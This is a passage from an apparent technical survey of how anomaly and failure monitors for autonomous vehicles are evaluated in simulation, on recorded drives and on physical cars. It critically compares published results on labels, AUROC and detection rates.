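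Another version is teacher-student training, which driving researchers often call "learning by cheating". A teacher, or expert, drives in the simulator using the simulator's exact state. A student network then receives the vehicle's sensor data from the same drives and learns to copy the teacher's actions. The simulator can generate as much training data as its capacity allows, without a human driver.

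The difficulty is that the teacher can respond to things the student can't observe. Suppose the teacher passes an empty parked van at 30 mph but stops whenever a pedestrian is behind it. In the van example, 40 of 2,040 vans hide someone. A student that minimizes squared error learns the teacher's average speed for each observation:

(2,000 × 30 + 40 × 0) / 2,040 ≈ 29.4 mph.

The teacher can see behind vans and never hits anyone, but a student that copies it hardly slows down. A careful driver who can't see behind the vans might pass every one at 15 mph, and the student can't learn to do that by copying this teacher.

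A monitor trained on the same drives doesn't have this problem, because it learns the average, which is the 2% chance that a van hides someone. The fallback can then set a speed appropriate to that risk.

### An expert with too much information

Nguyen and colleagues designed the LEAD expert to reduce this mismatch in CARLA. They identified three differences between what the expert and the student receive, and each has a counterpart in monitor design.

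The visibility difference comes from road users and traffic lights outside the student's camera view, which the new expert ignores. The uncertainty difference comes from exact speeds and accelerations, which let the old expert pull out safely in front of oncoming traffic every time, with almost no margin. The new expert brakes for nearby, visible hazards even if they are not on a collision course, drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and treats oncoming vehicles as larger than they are when it turns across their path.

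The changes that raised the student's score on long routes to 34.1 left the expert's own score at 73, so the old expert drove just as well but was a worse teacher. A labeling script can have the same fault. If exact state shows that two cars will clear each other by 30 centimeters, the script labels the moment safe, even though no onboard system could be sure of that gap and an alarm would be reasonable.

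The intent difference concerns the route, because the expert follows a detailed path while the student was given only one target point. When that point lay in the next lane, the student sometimes steered straight at it regardless of traffic. Changing where the target point enters the network raised the score from 34.1 to 40.7, and giving the student three target points raised it to 42.1. A monitor without the planned route has a similar problem, since a deliberate lane change can look like drifting. EvoEye's monitor avoids this by reading the planned path.

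Nguyen and colleagues also varied the sensors. In one set of tests with the same network size and a full view around the car, the student scored 43 on long routes with cameras alone, 52 with either lidar or radar added, and 54 with both. Differences of a few points are within the variation between training runs, but the gain from adding a second kind of sensor is probably real. This suggests that the cameras didn't capture some useful information, or that the network didn't extract it from the images.

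Their best student reached 62, still 11 points below the expert. The gap was far wider in a town the student had never driven in, where the student scored 4.0 and a privileged expert 58.5 on a different metric. The expert reads the new town's layout and traffic from the simulator, so it has much less to learn. A detector compared with an oracle monitor in an unfamiliar town would have the same disadvantage, and the measured gap would include poor generalization as well as the effect of information hidden from the detector.

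### Labels from reachability analysis

Simulator state can also label situations that no recorded drive has reached. Reachability analysis computes every starting state from which a system will end up in an unsafe state. *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers* (Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal, 2023) applies it to an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A camera on the wing feeds a neural network, which estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centerline. A simple controller then steers toward the line.

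Three numbers describe the aircraft's state *x*: its sideways position, its position along the runway and its heading. The researchers divided the possible states into a grid of about a million points. At each point they rendered the camera image and recorded how the controller would steer. From this they computed

*V*(*x*) = the smallest distance to the runway's edge over the next 8 seconds,

where the distance is negative once the aircraft has left the runway. If *V*(*x*) ≤ 0, the aircraft will run off, and every image from that state gets the label "anomalous". Despite the name, this is a failure label, because it depends on what the whole system will do.

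Gupta and colleagues repeated the calculation for three runways, two times of day and two kinds of sky. They trained a classifier on 240,000 labeled images. The classifier takes one image at a time and never receives the aircraft's state. In tests at a new time of day, including tests at two airports absent from the training data, it detected 90% to 97% of the anomalous images. Overall accuracy was 90% to 98%, but they report no separate false-positive rate.

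The labels captured failures that simpler labels missed. A label based on the size of the network's error would wrongly flag states where the network badly misjudged the aircraft's position but the aircraft stayed on the runway, and it would miss states where a small error grew until the aircraft ran off. Disagreement among five copies of the network was no better as a label, because the copies sometimes made the same mistake. The classifier also detected specific causes of failure, such as runway markings that the network confused with the centerline. It flagged one position near the edge by day but not at night, when the runway lights helped the network steer correctly.

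Most of the classifier's mistakes were close to the boundary between safe and unsafe states. Two states there can produce almost identical images even though only one leads off the runway. An onboard detector will have difficulty distinguishing such states, however exact the labels are. Designers could accept more false alarms near the boundary or use several frames instead of one.

The task is easier for an onboard detector than traffic would be, because nothing important is hidden and a single image shows most of the information in the three state numbers. In traffic, the state includes every other road user, some of them out of sight. Adding a few more dimensions would also make a grid with 101 points per dimension impossible to compute. One more vehicle, with its own position, heading and speed, would multiply the million points by about 100 million.

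The classifier also triggers a fallback that lowers the aircraft's speed by 0.01 m/s at each alarm. In one test condition, the fallback reduced the share of states from which the aircraft left the runway from 25.8% to 18.2%. This improvement is modest for a detector with such high recall, and the gentle braking may be one reason. At 25 images a second, the aircraft would need 20 seconds of continuous alarms to stop from its normal 5 m/s, but the analysis covers only the next 8 seconds.

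### Plans checked against the full scene

Wang and colleagues' noise test showed that many perception errors are harmless. *System-Level Safety Monitoring and Recovery for Perception Failures in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chakraborty, Feng and colleagues, 2024) presents SPARQ, a monitor designed to identify the harmful ones. SPARQ relies on another monitor to detect road users that perception has missed and report their position and speed. It then estimates whether the car's current plan is still safe.

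The researchers trained it on edited recordings of real traffic in Las Vegas, not on a simulator. They deleted a vehicle or pedestrian from the recorded scene and had a planner choose paths for the edited scene. They then put the road user back and scored the same paths by a list of rules, with avoiding collisions at the top. In other examples, they added a road user to the scene used for scoring. The score on the full scene determined whether the label was safe, risky or critical.

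On test scenes, SPARQ caught 92% of critical plans, and 72% of its critical alarms were correct. A worst-case method, which raises an alarm if the plan crosses any place the missed vehicle could reach, caught 99%, but only 30% of its alarms were correct. SPARQ can also check about 256 plans at once, 42 times a second, and suggest a safer one.

In the tests, SPARQ received the exact state of the missed road user, copied from the edited recording. On a real car, that information would have to come from another sensor or monitor, which would make its own errors. If every sensor missed the pedestrian, SPARQ would not receive the information at all. SPARQ is therefore partly an oracle monitor in these tests, even though its design could run on a vehicle. It still raised some false alarms when given exact information about what perception missed, with a precision of 72%.

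### A test with stepped inputs

A brief search of the literature found no study that runs the same anomaly detector on perceived state and then on simulator state, with the same scenes and labels. The experiments with paths, controllers and plans suggest that the difference could be large, but they can't supply a number for a detector. Such a test would need to vary what the detector reads in steps:

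1. The road users that the vehicle's own perception software reports.
2. The same list, plus the true state of every road user the sensors could see.
3. All of that, plus the true state of the hidden road users.

The improvement from step 1 to step 2 would measure the effect of information lost in perception, and the further improvement at step 3 would measure the effect of information the sensors never captured. Any shortfall at step 3 would come from uncertainty about the future, errors in the labels or the detector itself.

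Each step should add information without replacing any. A monitor has to predict what the driving system will do, and the system acts on the perceived list, so the monitor needs that list even when it also has the true one. If the true list contains a cyclist that the perceived list lacks, the car is about to drive as though the cyclist weren't there. A monitor with only the true list might wrongly predict that the car will brake. The mathematical guarantee that extra information never hurts an ideal detector also applies only when nothing is taken away.

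The driving system must keep using its own perception even when the monitor receives the true state. If the driving system received the true state too, many of the crashes would not happen. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, none of them did, so a detector would have had no crashes to detect. Researchers can avoid this problem by recording each drive once and changing only what the monitor reads from the recording.

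Cheng and colleagues' EvoEye data would be a good starting point for these experiments. For every drive, the data include both Apollo's messages and the simulator's position, heading, speed and acceleration for each road user. The monitor already accepts lists of any length, so it could take the true states as an additional list. The data would still need a record of which road users were visible at each moment, which segmentation cameras like those in *nuCarla* could provide.

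The van example shows what the results might look like. Suppose that perception misses 12 of the 60 pedestrians in plain view, and that it otherwise works perfectly. An ideal detector would then get these scores:

| Detector's input | Hazards found with no false alarms | AUROC | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived road users | 48 of 100 | 0.89 | 0.0051 |
| Plus true state of visible road users | 60 of 100 | 0.96 | 0.0039 |
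| Plus true state of hidden road users | 100 of 100 | 1.00 | 0 |

Hidden pedestrians account for 40 of the 52 missed hazards and most of the squared error, but AUROC rises more when perception improves (by 0.07) than when the hidden pedestrians are revealed (by 0.04). This is because the monitor already scores a street with a parked van higher than an empty one, even when it can't detect the pedestrian behind the van. When perception misses a pedestrian in the open, there is no similar cue to raise the score. A team that looked only at AUROC would conclude that perception was the bigger problem, which is another reason to report recall separately for visible and hidden hazards.

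Real detectors aren't ideal, so researchers would have to retrain the detector at each step. Otherwise, a network trained on Apollo's noisy lists might do badly on exact ones just because they differ from its training data. Researchers could also use a control from Khanzada and Kwon, adding true states from the wrong drive. If that improved the score, the gain would come from the larger network rather than the information.

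Running a reconstruction detector through the same steps would instead test whether its poor results come from missing information. EvoEye's autoencoder scored close to chance on highway crashes. If it still did so with the full simulator state, missing information could not be the main cause, and the likelier cause would be that the detector measures unfamiliarity. If it did much better, the method might become useful with better onboard perception.

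The test would also need many more crashes than the 25 in EvoEye's highway test set, where a difference of 12 percentage points in the share of crashes detected is only three crashes. The tens of thousands of frames don't make up for having so few crashes, because frames from the same drive are nearly identical. Uncertainty estimates should treat each drive as one case, as Khanzada and Kwon did with their routes.

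## Tests on recorded real driving

Recordings of real drives have no simulator state, but researchers can still score a monitor with information that the vehicle lacked at the time. After the drive, annotators draw boxes around road users in the sensor data, and maps provide the road edges. Labels can also draw on later parts of the recording, so a script can label the fifth second of a clip using positions from the eighth.

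These labels omit hidden objects that no sensor ever records. An annotator can infer that a pedestrian was behind a parked van if the pedestrian later steps out, but not if the pedestrian stays there until the car has passed.

Recordings also contain very few crashes, so researchers usually label the driving software's output instead. They run a planner on the recorded sensor data and check whether its path would have come too close to anything, or how far it strays from the path the human driver took.

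### What a planner's internal features add

*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (Advani, Hogale and Kumar, 2026) examines whether a monitor works better with access to a driving network's internals. The researchers ran VAD on the nuScenes recordings. VAD is an end-to-end planner that turns camera images into a six-point path for the next three seconds. They fitted every monitor on the training scenes and tested it on 5,119 frames from the separate validation scenes. A frame counted as a planning failure if VAD's path was on average more than 2 meters from the human driver's, or if it hit a road user that the human avoided. VAD failed on 31.4% of frames.

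The novelty detector did not use those labels. It reduced VAD's front-camera image features to 128 numbers, modeled how those numbers were distributed in the training data, and scored each new frame by how improbable its numbers were. Its AUROC was 0.500, which is chance level. When it used VAD's bird's-eye-view features, which describe the scene from above, its AUROC was 0.526.

A small network trained on the failure labels did far better, scoring 0.844 from VAD's 512 internal planning features. But a similar network scored 0.900 from only 24 numbers describing the car's own motion, the route command (such as "turn left") and the planned path. Adding the 512 internal features gave 0.890, so they brought no measurable benefit.

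A different baseline could have reversed that conclusion. A baseline using only the car's motion and the command scored 0.753, and one using only the path and the command scored 0.815. The internal features would have looked valuable against either one.

The table gives the AUROCs for this label and five others.

| What counts as a failure | Internal planning features | Vehicle motion, command and planned path | Both |
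|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from human's path over 2 m, or a new collision | 0.844 | 0.900 | 0.890 |
| Average distance over 2 m | 0.868 | 0.924 | 0.917 |
| Over 1 m to one side after 3 s | 0.875 | 0.909 | 0.903 |
| Heading over 10° from the human's | 0.910 | 0.922 | 0.925 |
| Within 1 m of another road user | 0.705 | 0.703 | – |
| Touching the road boundary when the human didn't | 0.780 | 0.818 | 0.802 |

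### When the label is partly an input

The scores in the top rows are partly circular. The label measures the distance between the planned path and the human's path, and the monitor already has the planned path. It only has to estimate the human's path, and the car's current motion is a good predictor of that. If the car is traveling at 30 mph and VAD's path implies 20, the two paths will probably end up more than 2 meters apart, which the monitor can predict without any information about the street.

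VAD's path can also differ from the human's without being dangerous. If VAD follows the human's route exactly but drives about 2.6 mph slower, the average distance between the two paths over the six points exceeds 2 meters and the frame counts as a failure. Differences in speed and timing were common. After three seconds, 79.2% of VAD's paths were more than 1 meter ahead of or behind the human's position, and 31.5% were more than 1 meter to one side.

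A monitor can also score well on the heading label just by detecting turns, because heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns. The route command alone scored 0.795, even though it contains no information about the scene. If 10% of frames were turns, and the planner failed in half of those but in only 2% of the others, a monitor whose only input was whether the car is turning would have an AUROC of 0.84. It still couldn't tell which turns the planner would fail in. On strongly curved paths, where heading errors were most common, all of Advani and colleagues' monitors were near chance.

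To reduce the circularity, they added the two labels in the bottom rows, which depend on annotated road users and on the map, neither of which the monitor with 24 numbers has. Its score for clearance from other road users fell to 0.703. VAD's internal features did no better, even though they come from camera images that showed many of those road users. A score of 0.703 is surprisingly high for a monitor with no information about other road users. It may have learned that VAD's plans pass close to others more often at certain speeds or in certain maneuvers.

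The lack of geometry can't fully explain the drop, because the same monitor scored 0.818 on road-boundary contact without the map. Turning may raise this score too, since a path is more likely to cross the road's edge in a bend.

All of these tests were open loop. The recorded car follows the human driver's path whatever VAD plans, so later images never show the results of a bad plan. If VAD plans a path that passes too close to a cyclist three seconds ahead, it might correct the path when it plans again half a second later. Small steering errors that would build up if VAD were driving have no effect on the recording. The labels therefore identify bad plans, but it is unknown how many would have led to crashes.

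### Novelty and map errors

Novelty was more useful for detecting perception errors. Advani and colleagues repeated the audit on LaneSegNet, a network that maps the surrounding lanes from seven cameras. They tested on 4,439 frames and labeled a frame as a failure if the lanes LaneSegNet found were on average more than half a meter out of place. The best novelty detector scored 0.729. A network trained on failure labels scored 0.773 using the same kind of bird's-eye-view features, and another that used only LaneSegNet's finished map scored 0.825.

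Odd-looking scenes may well be harder to map, whereas VAD's disagreements with human drivers mostly concern speed on ordinary roads. However, the map label covers only lanes that LaneSegNet matched to real ones, so a lane that LaneSegNet missed entirely doesn't count as an error.

### Predicting plans that come too close

RiskMonitor, from *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), estimates only whether a planner's path will come within a meter of another road user in the next three seconds. One version uses only the planner's internal features for its own path and for each road user. The full version also uses the distance and direction from each planned point to the position the planner predicts for each road user at that time.

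The researchers trained RiskMonitor on 700 nuScenes scenes and tested it on the other 150, with four planners including VAD. Between 7.4% and 8.1% of plans counted as collisions. Most were probably close passes, since VAD's own evaluation, which checks for overlapping bounding boxes, gives a collision rate of only 0.35% at three seconds. The full version of RiskMonitor had an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.91 on all four planners. At the threshold that caught half the collisions, its precision was between 47% and 63%.

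Xiong and colleagues also counted alarms as events, treating consecutive alarm frames as one alarm. At one false alarm every two minutes, the full version detected 34% to 54% of collision episodes, depending on the planner. At one every 30 seconds, it detected 71% to 84%. The validation scenes contain only 50 minutes of driving, far too little to measure a rate such as one false alarm per hour.

On VAD, RiskMonitor scored 0.85 with internal features alone and 0.91 in its full version. Advani and colleagues scored only about 0.70 on the same planner and recordings, also with a one-meter limit, but they labeled the frames differently. RiskMonitor's labeling rule uses axis-aligned boxes and includes every annotated object, while Advani and colleagues used rotated boxes for vehicles and pedestrians only. The share of positive frames was 7.7% in one study and 12.8% in the other. The networks also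 differ, so the cause of the gap can't be determined from the published results.

The two studies' results on internal features are easier to reconcile. RiskMonitor performed better with every planner when it also received the planner's explicit predictions, which a monitor could read without access to the network's internals. Xiong and colleagues did not train a version on those predictions alone, so their results don't show whether internal features would help a monitor that already had the predictions. A simple rule that checked the planner's predictions for overlaps had about the same average precision as the version that read only internal features.

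### Road users that the planner missed

RiskMonitor also reports how often the planner had not detected the object it was about to hit, which is rarely measured in this field. This was true of 11% to 21% of the collisions, depending on the planner. Annotators had marked these objects, so some sensor must have recorded them at some point, though perhaps not clearly at the moment of planning. In most of these cases, then, the information was lost in perception, unlike the case of the pedestrian who stays behind the van.

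With the threshold set for a 10% false-positive rate, the internal-features version caught 57% to 66% of collisions with detected objects but only 13% to 52% of collisions with missed ones. The full version's results depended on the planner. On VAD, it caught 70% of collisions with detected objects and 75% of those with missed ones. On UniAD, another of the four planners, it caught 79% and 17.5%, respectively.

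The planners' designs probably explain the contrast. VAD passes its 100 most confident candidate objects to the monitor, including some with too little confidence to count as detections. UniAD passes on only the objects it is tracking, so the monitor receives little information about an object that UniAD missed. The UniAD results also exclude the 1,369 frames, out of 6,019, in which the planner tracked no vehicle, and these could include some of its worst misses.

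Xiong and colleagues then used the alarms to trigger braking in NeuroNCAP, a simulator that renders new camera views from nuScenes recordings. After retraining on other simulated scenes, the full version reduced UniAD's collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%, while the simple overlap rule reduced it to 33.3%. Every scenario was designed to be dangerous, so the test couldn't measure the harm from unnecessary braking.

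### Prediction errors that matter to the planner

A monitor can also wait to see whether the planner's predictions come true. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car in the next lane that the software predicts will go straight. The prediction is just as wrong if the car turns away as it is if the car turns into the self-driving vehicle's lane, but only the second mistake is harmful. The paper's detector responds only to harmful mistakes.

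The detector uses the planner's cost function, which gives higher costs to worse situations, such as a short time to collision. The prediction module supplies *M* possible futures for each road user, and the planner computes a cost for each. When the moment arrives, the detector compares the actual cost *c* with the predicted costs, sorted from lowest to highest:

alarm if *c* ≥ *ĉ*₍*M*−*n*₎,

where *n* sets how many of the predicted costs may exceed *c*. With *M* = 100 and *n* = 4, the alarm goes off if the situation is at least as bad as the 96th of the 100 sorted costs. If the software had correctly expected the car to cut in, many of the predicted costs would be high too and there would be no alarm. The detector therefore catches harmful surprises as they happen, and it can miss a danger that the software predicted but the planner handled badly.

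For the main test, Farid and colleagues used 260 scenarios from nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving. Their own planner drove and other road users reacted to it, so the test was partly a simulation. They labeled 2,568 short prediction periods by looking at plots of predicted and actual paths, without seeing the planner's costs, and marked 3.5% as harmful errors. Their detector's AUROC was 0.946, compared with 0.864 for a time-to-collision rule and 0.693 for a detector that raised an alarm whenever a movement was improbable.

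At its best threshold, chosen on the test data, the cost-based detector had a false-positive rate of 8.4% and missed 7.9% of the harmful errors. Because harmful errors were rare, these rates meant about 83 correct alarms and 208 false ones.

In 527 scenarios that people had driven without a collision, the improbability detector flagged 58.5% of the prediction periods, while the cost-based detector flagged 5% to 6%. Real road users evidently often do improbable things, most of which don't affect the car.

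### Detectors built on pretrained models

Networks trained on huge image collections can supply richer features than a network trained on a single driving dataset. In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) fitted statistical models to such features from the training images of Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes. They used Cityscapes validation images as the normal test cases and images from other datasets as the anomalies. Each image's label therefore depends only on its source dataset, not on whether the scene is dangerous.

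The best detector used Grounding DINO, a network built to find objects from text descriptions. Its AUROC was 0.95 on Lost and Found, which contains real photographs of small obstacles on roads, and 0.99 on Cityscapes images with artificial objects added. The best of seven older methods scored 0.80 and 0.61 on these sets. At the threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the Grounding DINO detector missed 16% of the Lost and Found images, 2% of those with artificial objects, 36% of those with light artificial fog and 35% of those with real rain.

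The test with artificial objects is better controlled because its streets and cameras are the same as in the normal images, although a detector might respond to traces of the editing. Lost and Found was a separate recording project, so differences besides the objects could contribute to scores on it.

Keser and colleagues also tested whether unfamiliar images caused errors. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes to assign a class to each pixel and ran them on street images from India. For one network, the standard overlap score rose from 43.6% on all the images to 49.4% on the most familiar quarter. The other two improved by four to five points. Novelty is therefore related to perception errors, as it was for LaneSegNet, but a car that trusted its cameras only a quarter of the time would not be practical.

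The danger of using the dataset as a label is clearest in a study of road damage. In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles*, Runwal, Gajare and colleagues (2026) trained an image anomaly detector called FCDD with clean roads from Cityscapes and damaged roads from RDD2022, which was collected in other countries with other cameras. Trained on 31,386 images and tested on 7,643, the detector reached an AUROC of about 1.00. But a detector can separate these datasets by camera or location without recognizing any damage. The researchers attribute the near-perfect score largely to this difference between the datasets, and FCDD's heat maps also responded to ordinary lane markings.

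The study mainly tested whether a vision-language model, Cosmos-Reason1-7B, could classify scenes as normal or anomalous. On 2,162 images from the same two datasets, the best version flagged 47% of the damaged roads and 38% of the clean ones. Its precision was 83%, but random alarms would have been right about 79% of the time, because 79% of the images showed damage. On staged clips from British hazard-perception tests, it detected 51 of 66 hazards and raised 84 false alarms on 180 normal samples. A version compressed to 4-bit numbers detected only 7 of the 66 hazards.

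In *SAVANT*, Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025) avoided the two-dataset problem by taking both normal and anomalous images from CODA, a collection of unusual real road scenes. They looked for familiar objects in the wrong context, such as traffic lights on the back of a truck. A Gemini model drafted the labels, and two people reviewed and corrected 5,078 of them. The researchers set aside 1,020 of the corrected images as a balanced test set and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on the rest.

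Training raised the small model's accuracy from 55% to 94% and its recall from 48% to 91%. The trained model still raised false alarms on about 3% of normal images. The training and test labels came from the same Gemini drafts and the same two reviewers, so part of the gain may come from the model learning their idea of an anomaly. The same caution applies to the 88% accuracy of the Gemini model that drafted the labels. These vision-language models are old or small by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may do much better, but a better model would not fix labels that mark unusual scenes instead of dangerous ones.

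*AD4AD* (Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues, 2026) also benchmarks pretrained image features, but it belongs with the simulation evidence because its images come from AnoVox, the CARLA dataset of strange objects. It tested eight detectors, designed mainly for factory inspection and trained only on normal frames, on 1,850 frames from ten road scenes. Several had an AUROC of 0.99 or more for whole images, but they were much worse at locating the object. PatchCore, for example, scored 0.99 on whole images, while its average precision for individual pixels was between 0.02 and 0.09, depending on the network that supplied the features.

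PatchCore could therefore detect that a frame contained an anomaly but not reliably locate it. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to its lack of information about position. With only ten scenes, PatchCore might also have learned to recognize something else about the frames with anomalies. Training and testing on different scenes would help to rule this out, but Genilotti and colleagues don't specify whether they did so.

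### Where recordings agree with simulation

The recordings support the finding that novelty predicts failure poorly in ordinary traffic. EvoEye's autoencoder predicted simulated highway crashes little better than chance, and image novelty predicted VAD's planning failures no better than chance. Novelty predicted perception errors better, which is consistent with the success of reconstruction-error detectors in simulated fog and rain.

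These tests also strengthen the case for training on failures. Advani and colleagues' LaneSegNet monitors used the same kinds of features with and without failure labels. With the labels, AUROC rose from 0.679 to 0.753 for image features and from 0.729 to 0.773 for bird's-eye-view features. As with EvoEye, the classifiers also differed, so the labels may not account for all of the gain. These gains are smaller than the gain on VAD, so the benefit depends heavily on the type of failure.

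Recordings can't confirm the simulated results on crash warnings because the cars in them rarely crash. They also can't show whether braking after an alarm would have helped, but tests on a moving vehicle can, at least at low speed.

Recordings could, however, support part of the experiment in which a detector gets more exact information at each step. Researchers could first run RiskMonitor on nuScenes with the planner's own detections, then retrain it with annotated boxes added for the road users the planner missed. The final step, adding every hidden road user, would require a simulator.

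## Tests on physical vehicles and the step from simulation to the road

Researchers who test a moving physical car have no simulator to supply the labels, so they have to either stage the scene so that they know what is in it or track the vehicle with cameras around the course. Both methods need a small, prepared area. Two tests of anomaly detectors on full-size cars in 2026 were demonstrations that reported no error rates, and the measurements come from model cars.

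### A person lying in the road

*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) tested two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a German parking lot. The car had lidar, cameras and a satellite positioning sensor, but the anomaly monitor used only the front color camera.

That monitor was tested in one scenario, with a person lying in the car's path. The perception software could recognize pedestrians, but its training data included nobody lying down. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, and the car made an emergency stop. The researchers judged the result qualitatively from an operator's display and did not report the number of runs, the stopping distance or the false-alarm rate.

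Aslam and colleagues then retrained the perception software on the recorded scene and repeated the test. This time the software recognized a pedestrian, the monitor raised no alarm, and the car made no emergency stop. They count this as an improvement, but the person was still in the road. The car's ordinary planner now had to brake, and the paper doesn't report whether it did. A team that relies on such a monitor for emergency stops should check after each retraining that the planner brakes for whatever the monitor no longer flags.

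The second monitor compares the objects that separate camera and lidar networks detect near the car. The researchers attached a poster of a car to a box and put the box on the road. The camera network classified it as a truck, the lidar network gave it no class, and the disagreement triggered an emergency stop. In the full design, a majority vote excludes a network that disagrees with the others, but with only two networks there is no majority when they disagree. The design also switches to simpler, rule-based lidar perception after an anomaly alarm, but the researchers have not yet tested that switch.

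### One reference image

*Real-World On-Vehicle Evaluation of Embedding-Based Anomaly Detection* (Schotschneider, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector on an Audi A6 research car in urban and rural scenes. The detector needs no training on driving data. DINOv3, a pretrained image network, turns each small patch of the camera image into a list of numbers. The detector compares that list with the lists for every patch of a single photograph of a normal road, and marks the patch as anomalous if even the best match is poor. *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), an earlier simulation study, used a database of normal scenes instead of one photograph.

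On the Audi, the detector processed 12.5 images per second from the front camera, or one for every 1.1 meters of travel at 30 mph. The researchers placed toys, tires and inflatable objects in the scenes, and kept pedestrians out of the reference image so that people would count as anomalies. The detector highlighted the unusual objects. The road results show that the method can run on a moving car, but they are example images and short sequences with no count of hits or false alarms, so they don't show how often the detector is right.

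Its scores on public image collections suggest that false alarms could be a serious problem. The AUROC was 0.93 on Road Anomaly, where most of the strange objects are large, but 0.62 on the Lost and Found images from the Fishyscapes benchmark, which have smaller obstacles and more cluttered backgrounds. On those images, a threshold that caught 95% of the anomalous pixels would also flag 93% of the normal ones. Schotschneider and colleagues expect more reference images to help, but they wanted to test the limits of using just one.

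The Audi carried a workstation graphics card, which would be expensive for an ordinary car, but some detectors can run fast enough on smaller computers. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, De Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) sped up a different image anomaly detector to 75 frames per second on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for robots and vehicles.

### A model car with deliberate faults

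*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving car with one front camera, on an indoor track about 20 meters around. An overhead camera followed a colored marker on the car, and a frame counted as unsafe if the car was too far from the center of the track. The overhead view supplied labels that the car could not have computed, as a simulator's exact state does.

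The researchers recorded 25 normal drives and 37 drives with a fault; the faulty drives contained 22,253 frames. The faults were darkness, blur, noise added to the steering and throttle commands (which they call "bias"), and delayed or frozen images. A small network estimated from a single image whether the car would be safe up to 50 frames later. Its AUROC averaged 0.94 in normal driving but 0.68 to 0.77 with the faults, and the network was badly overconfident.

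To measure overconfidence, the researchers sorted the predictions into 15 groups by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵦ / *N*) |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|,

where *n*ᵦ is the number of predictions in group *b* and *N* is the total. If predictions made with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, that group contributes a gap of 0.2, weighted by its share of the predictions.

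Their correction pulls the network's probability *p* toward 50% when something looks anomalous:

ln(*p*′ / (1 − *p*′)) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) / *T*, with *T* = *T*₀ exp(*w*₁ρ + *w*₂δ).

Here *p*′ is the corrected probability, and *T*₀, *w*₁ and *w*₂ are fitted constants. The image score ρ is an autoencoder's reconstruction error. The dynamics score δ measures unusual patterns in the steering commands and in a world model's uncertainty about what comes next. *T* = 1 leaves the probability unchanged, while *T* = 2 lowers 95% to 81%. The method also averages the network's predictions over each image and eight slightly altered copies.

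Across the four faults, the average calibration error (the typical gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.274 without correction, 0.184 with the best existing method and 0.116 with the new one. The new method's error in normal driving was about the same, at 0.121. Mao and colleagues had fitted the correction using other disturbances, such as artificial fog and mismatched steering commands, so it carried over to kinds of fault it had not been fitted to.

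The correction did not change how the car drove. It also can't identify which unfamiliar frames are dangerous, because it mainly makes the predictor less certain about all of them.

### When a steering fault shows up in the image

Mao and colleagues started from the common assumption that an image score would miss steering and timing faults, because each frame still shows an ordinary track. The table gives each score's AUROC for distinguishing faulty drives from normal ones.

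| Fault | Frames labeled safe | Image score | Dynamics score | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 63.4% | 0.899 | 0.608 | 0.897 |
| Blur | 70.7% | 0.798 | 0.516 | 0.785 |
| Steering and throttle noise | 47.6% | 0.813 | 0.669 | 0.843 |
| Delay | 42.6% | 0.809 | 0.558 | 0.810 |

The image score detected the steering and delay faults slightly better than blur. When noise pushes the car off its usual line, the camera records the track from positions and angles that were rare in the training drives, and the autoencoder reconstructs those images poorly. The dynamics score helped a little to detect steering noise, but adding it to the image score did not measurably improve calibration.

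A camera can therefore reveal some non-visual faults, at least on a car that steers by its camera around a tight track. However, the image score responds to the fault's effect on the car's position, so an alarm may come only after the car has begun to drift. Mao and colleagues did not report the length of this delay. They expect the dynamics score to matter more for faults that don't affect the image. For example, weak brakes would not change the view of an open road until the car needed to stop.

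The blurred drives are another example of unfamiliar driving that was not especially dangerous, according to the labels. The car was within the safe distance in 70.7% of their frames, compared with 52.5% of normal frames, so an alarm on every frame of those drives would have been wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

### The same courses in simulation and reality

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how well simulated failures match physical ones. The reality gap is the difference between a system's behavior in simulation and its behavior on a physical vehicle. They used a small car based on the DonkeyCar design, with a camera and a depth sensor, and built a virtual copy of the car and its tracks. Infrared cameras recorded the positions of the real car and obstacles to within a millimeter.

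The study compared DAVE-2, trained on real camera images, with a modular driving system that found obstacles with the depth sensor. Each drove in full simulation, in reality, and in two intermediate settings. In the "vehicle-in-the-loop" setting, the real car moved but its driving system received simulated sensor data. In "mixed reality", the system received real sensor data with virtual objects added.

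Neither system failed on an easy course in any setting. The table shows how many runs ended in a collision or lane departure on the harder tests.

| System and test | Simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, obstacles at a turn | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Depth sensor, obstacles at a turn | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
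| Depth sensor, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced camera-system failures at the turn that never happened in reality, and it reproduced none of the real failures in the unfamiliar room. A safety team could not have corrected for this by treating the simulator as generally too harsh or too lenient. The exact failure rates are uncertain because there were so few runs.

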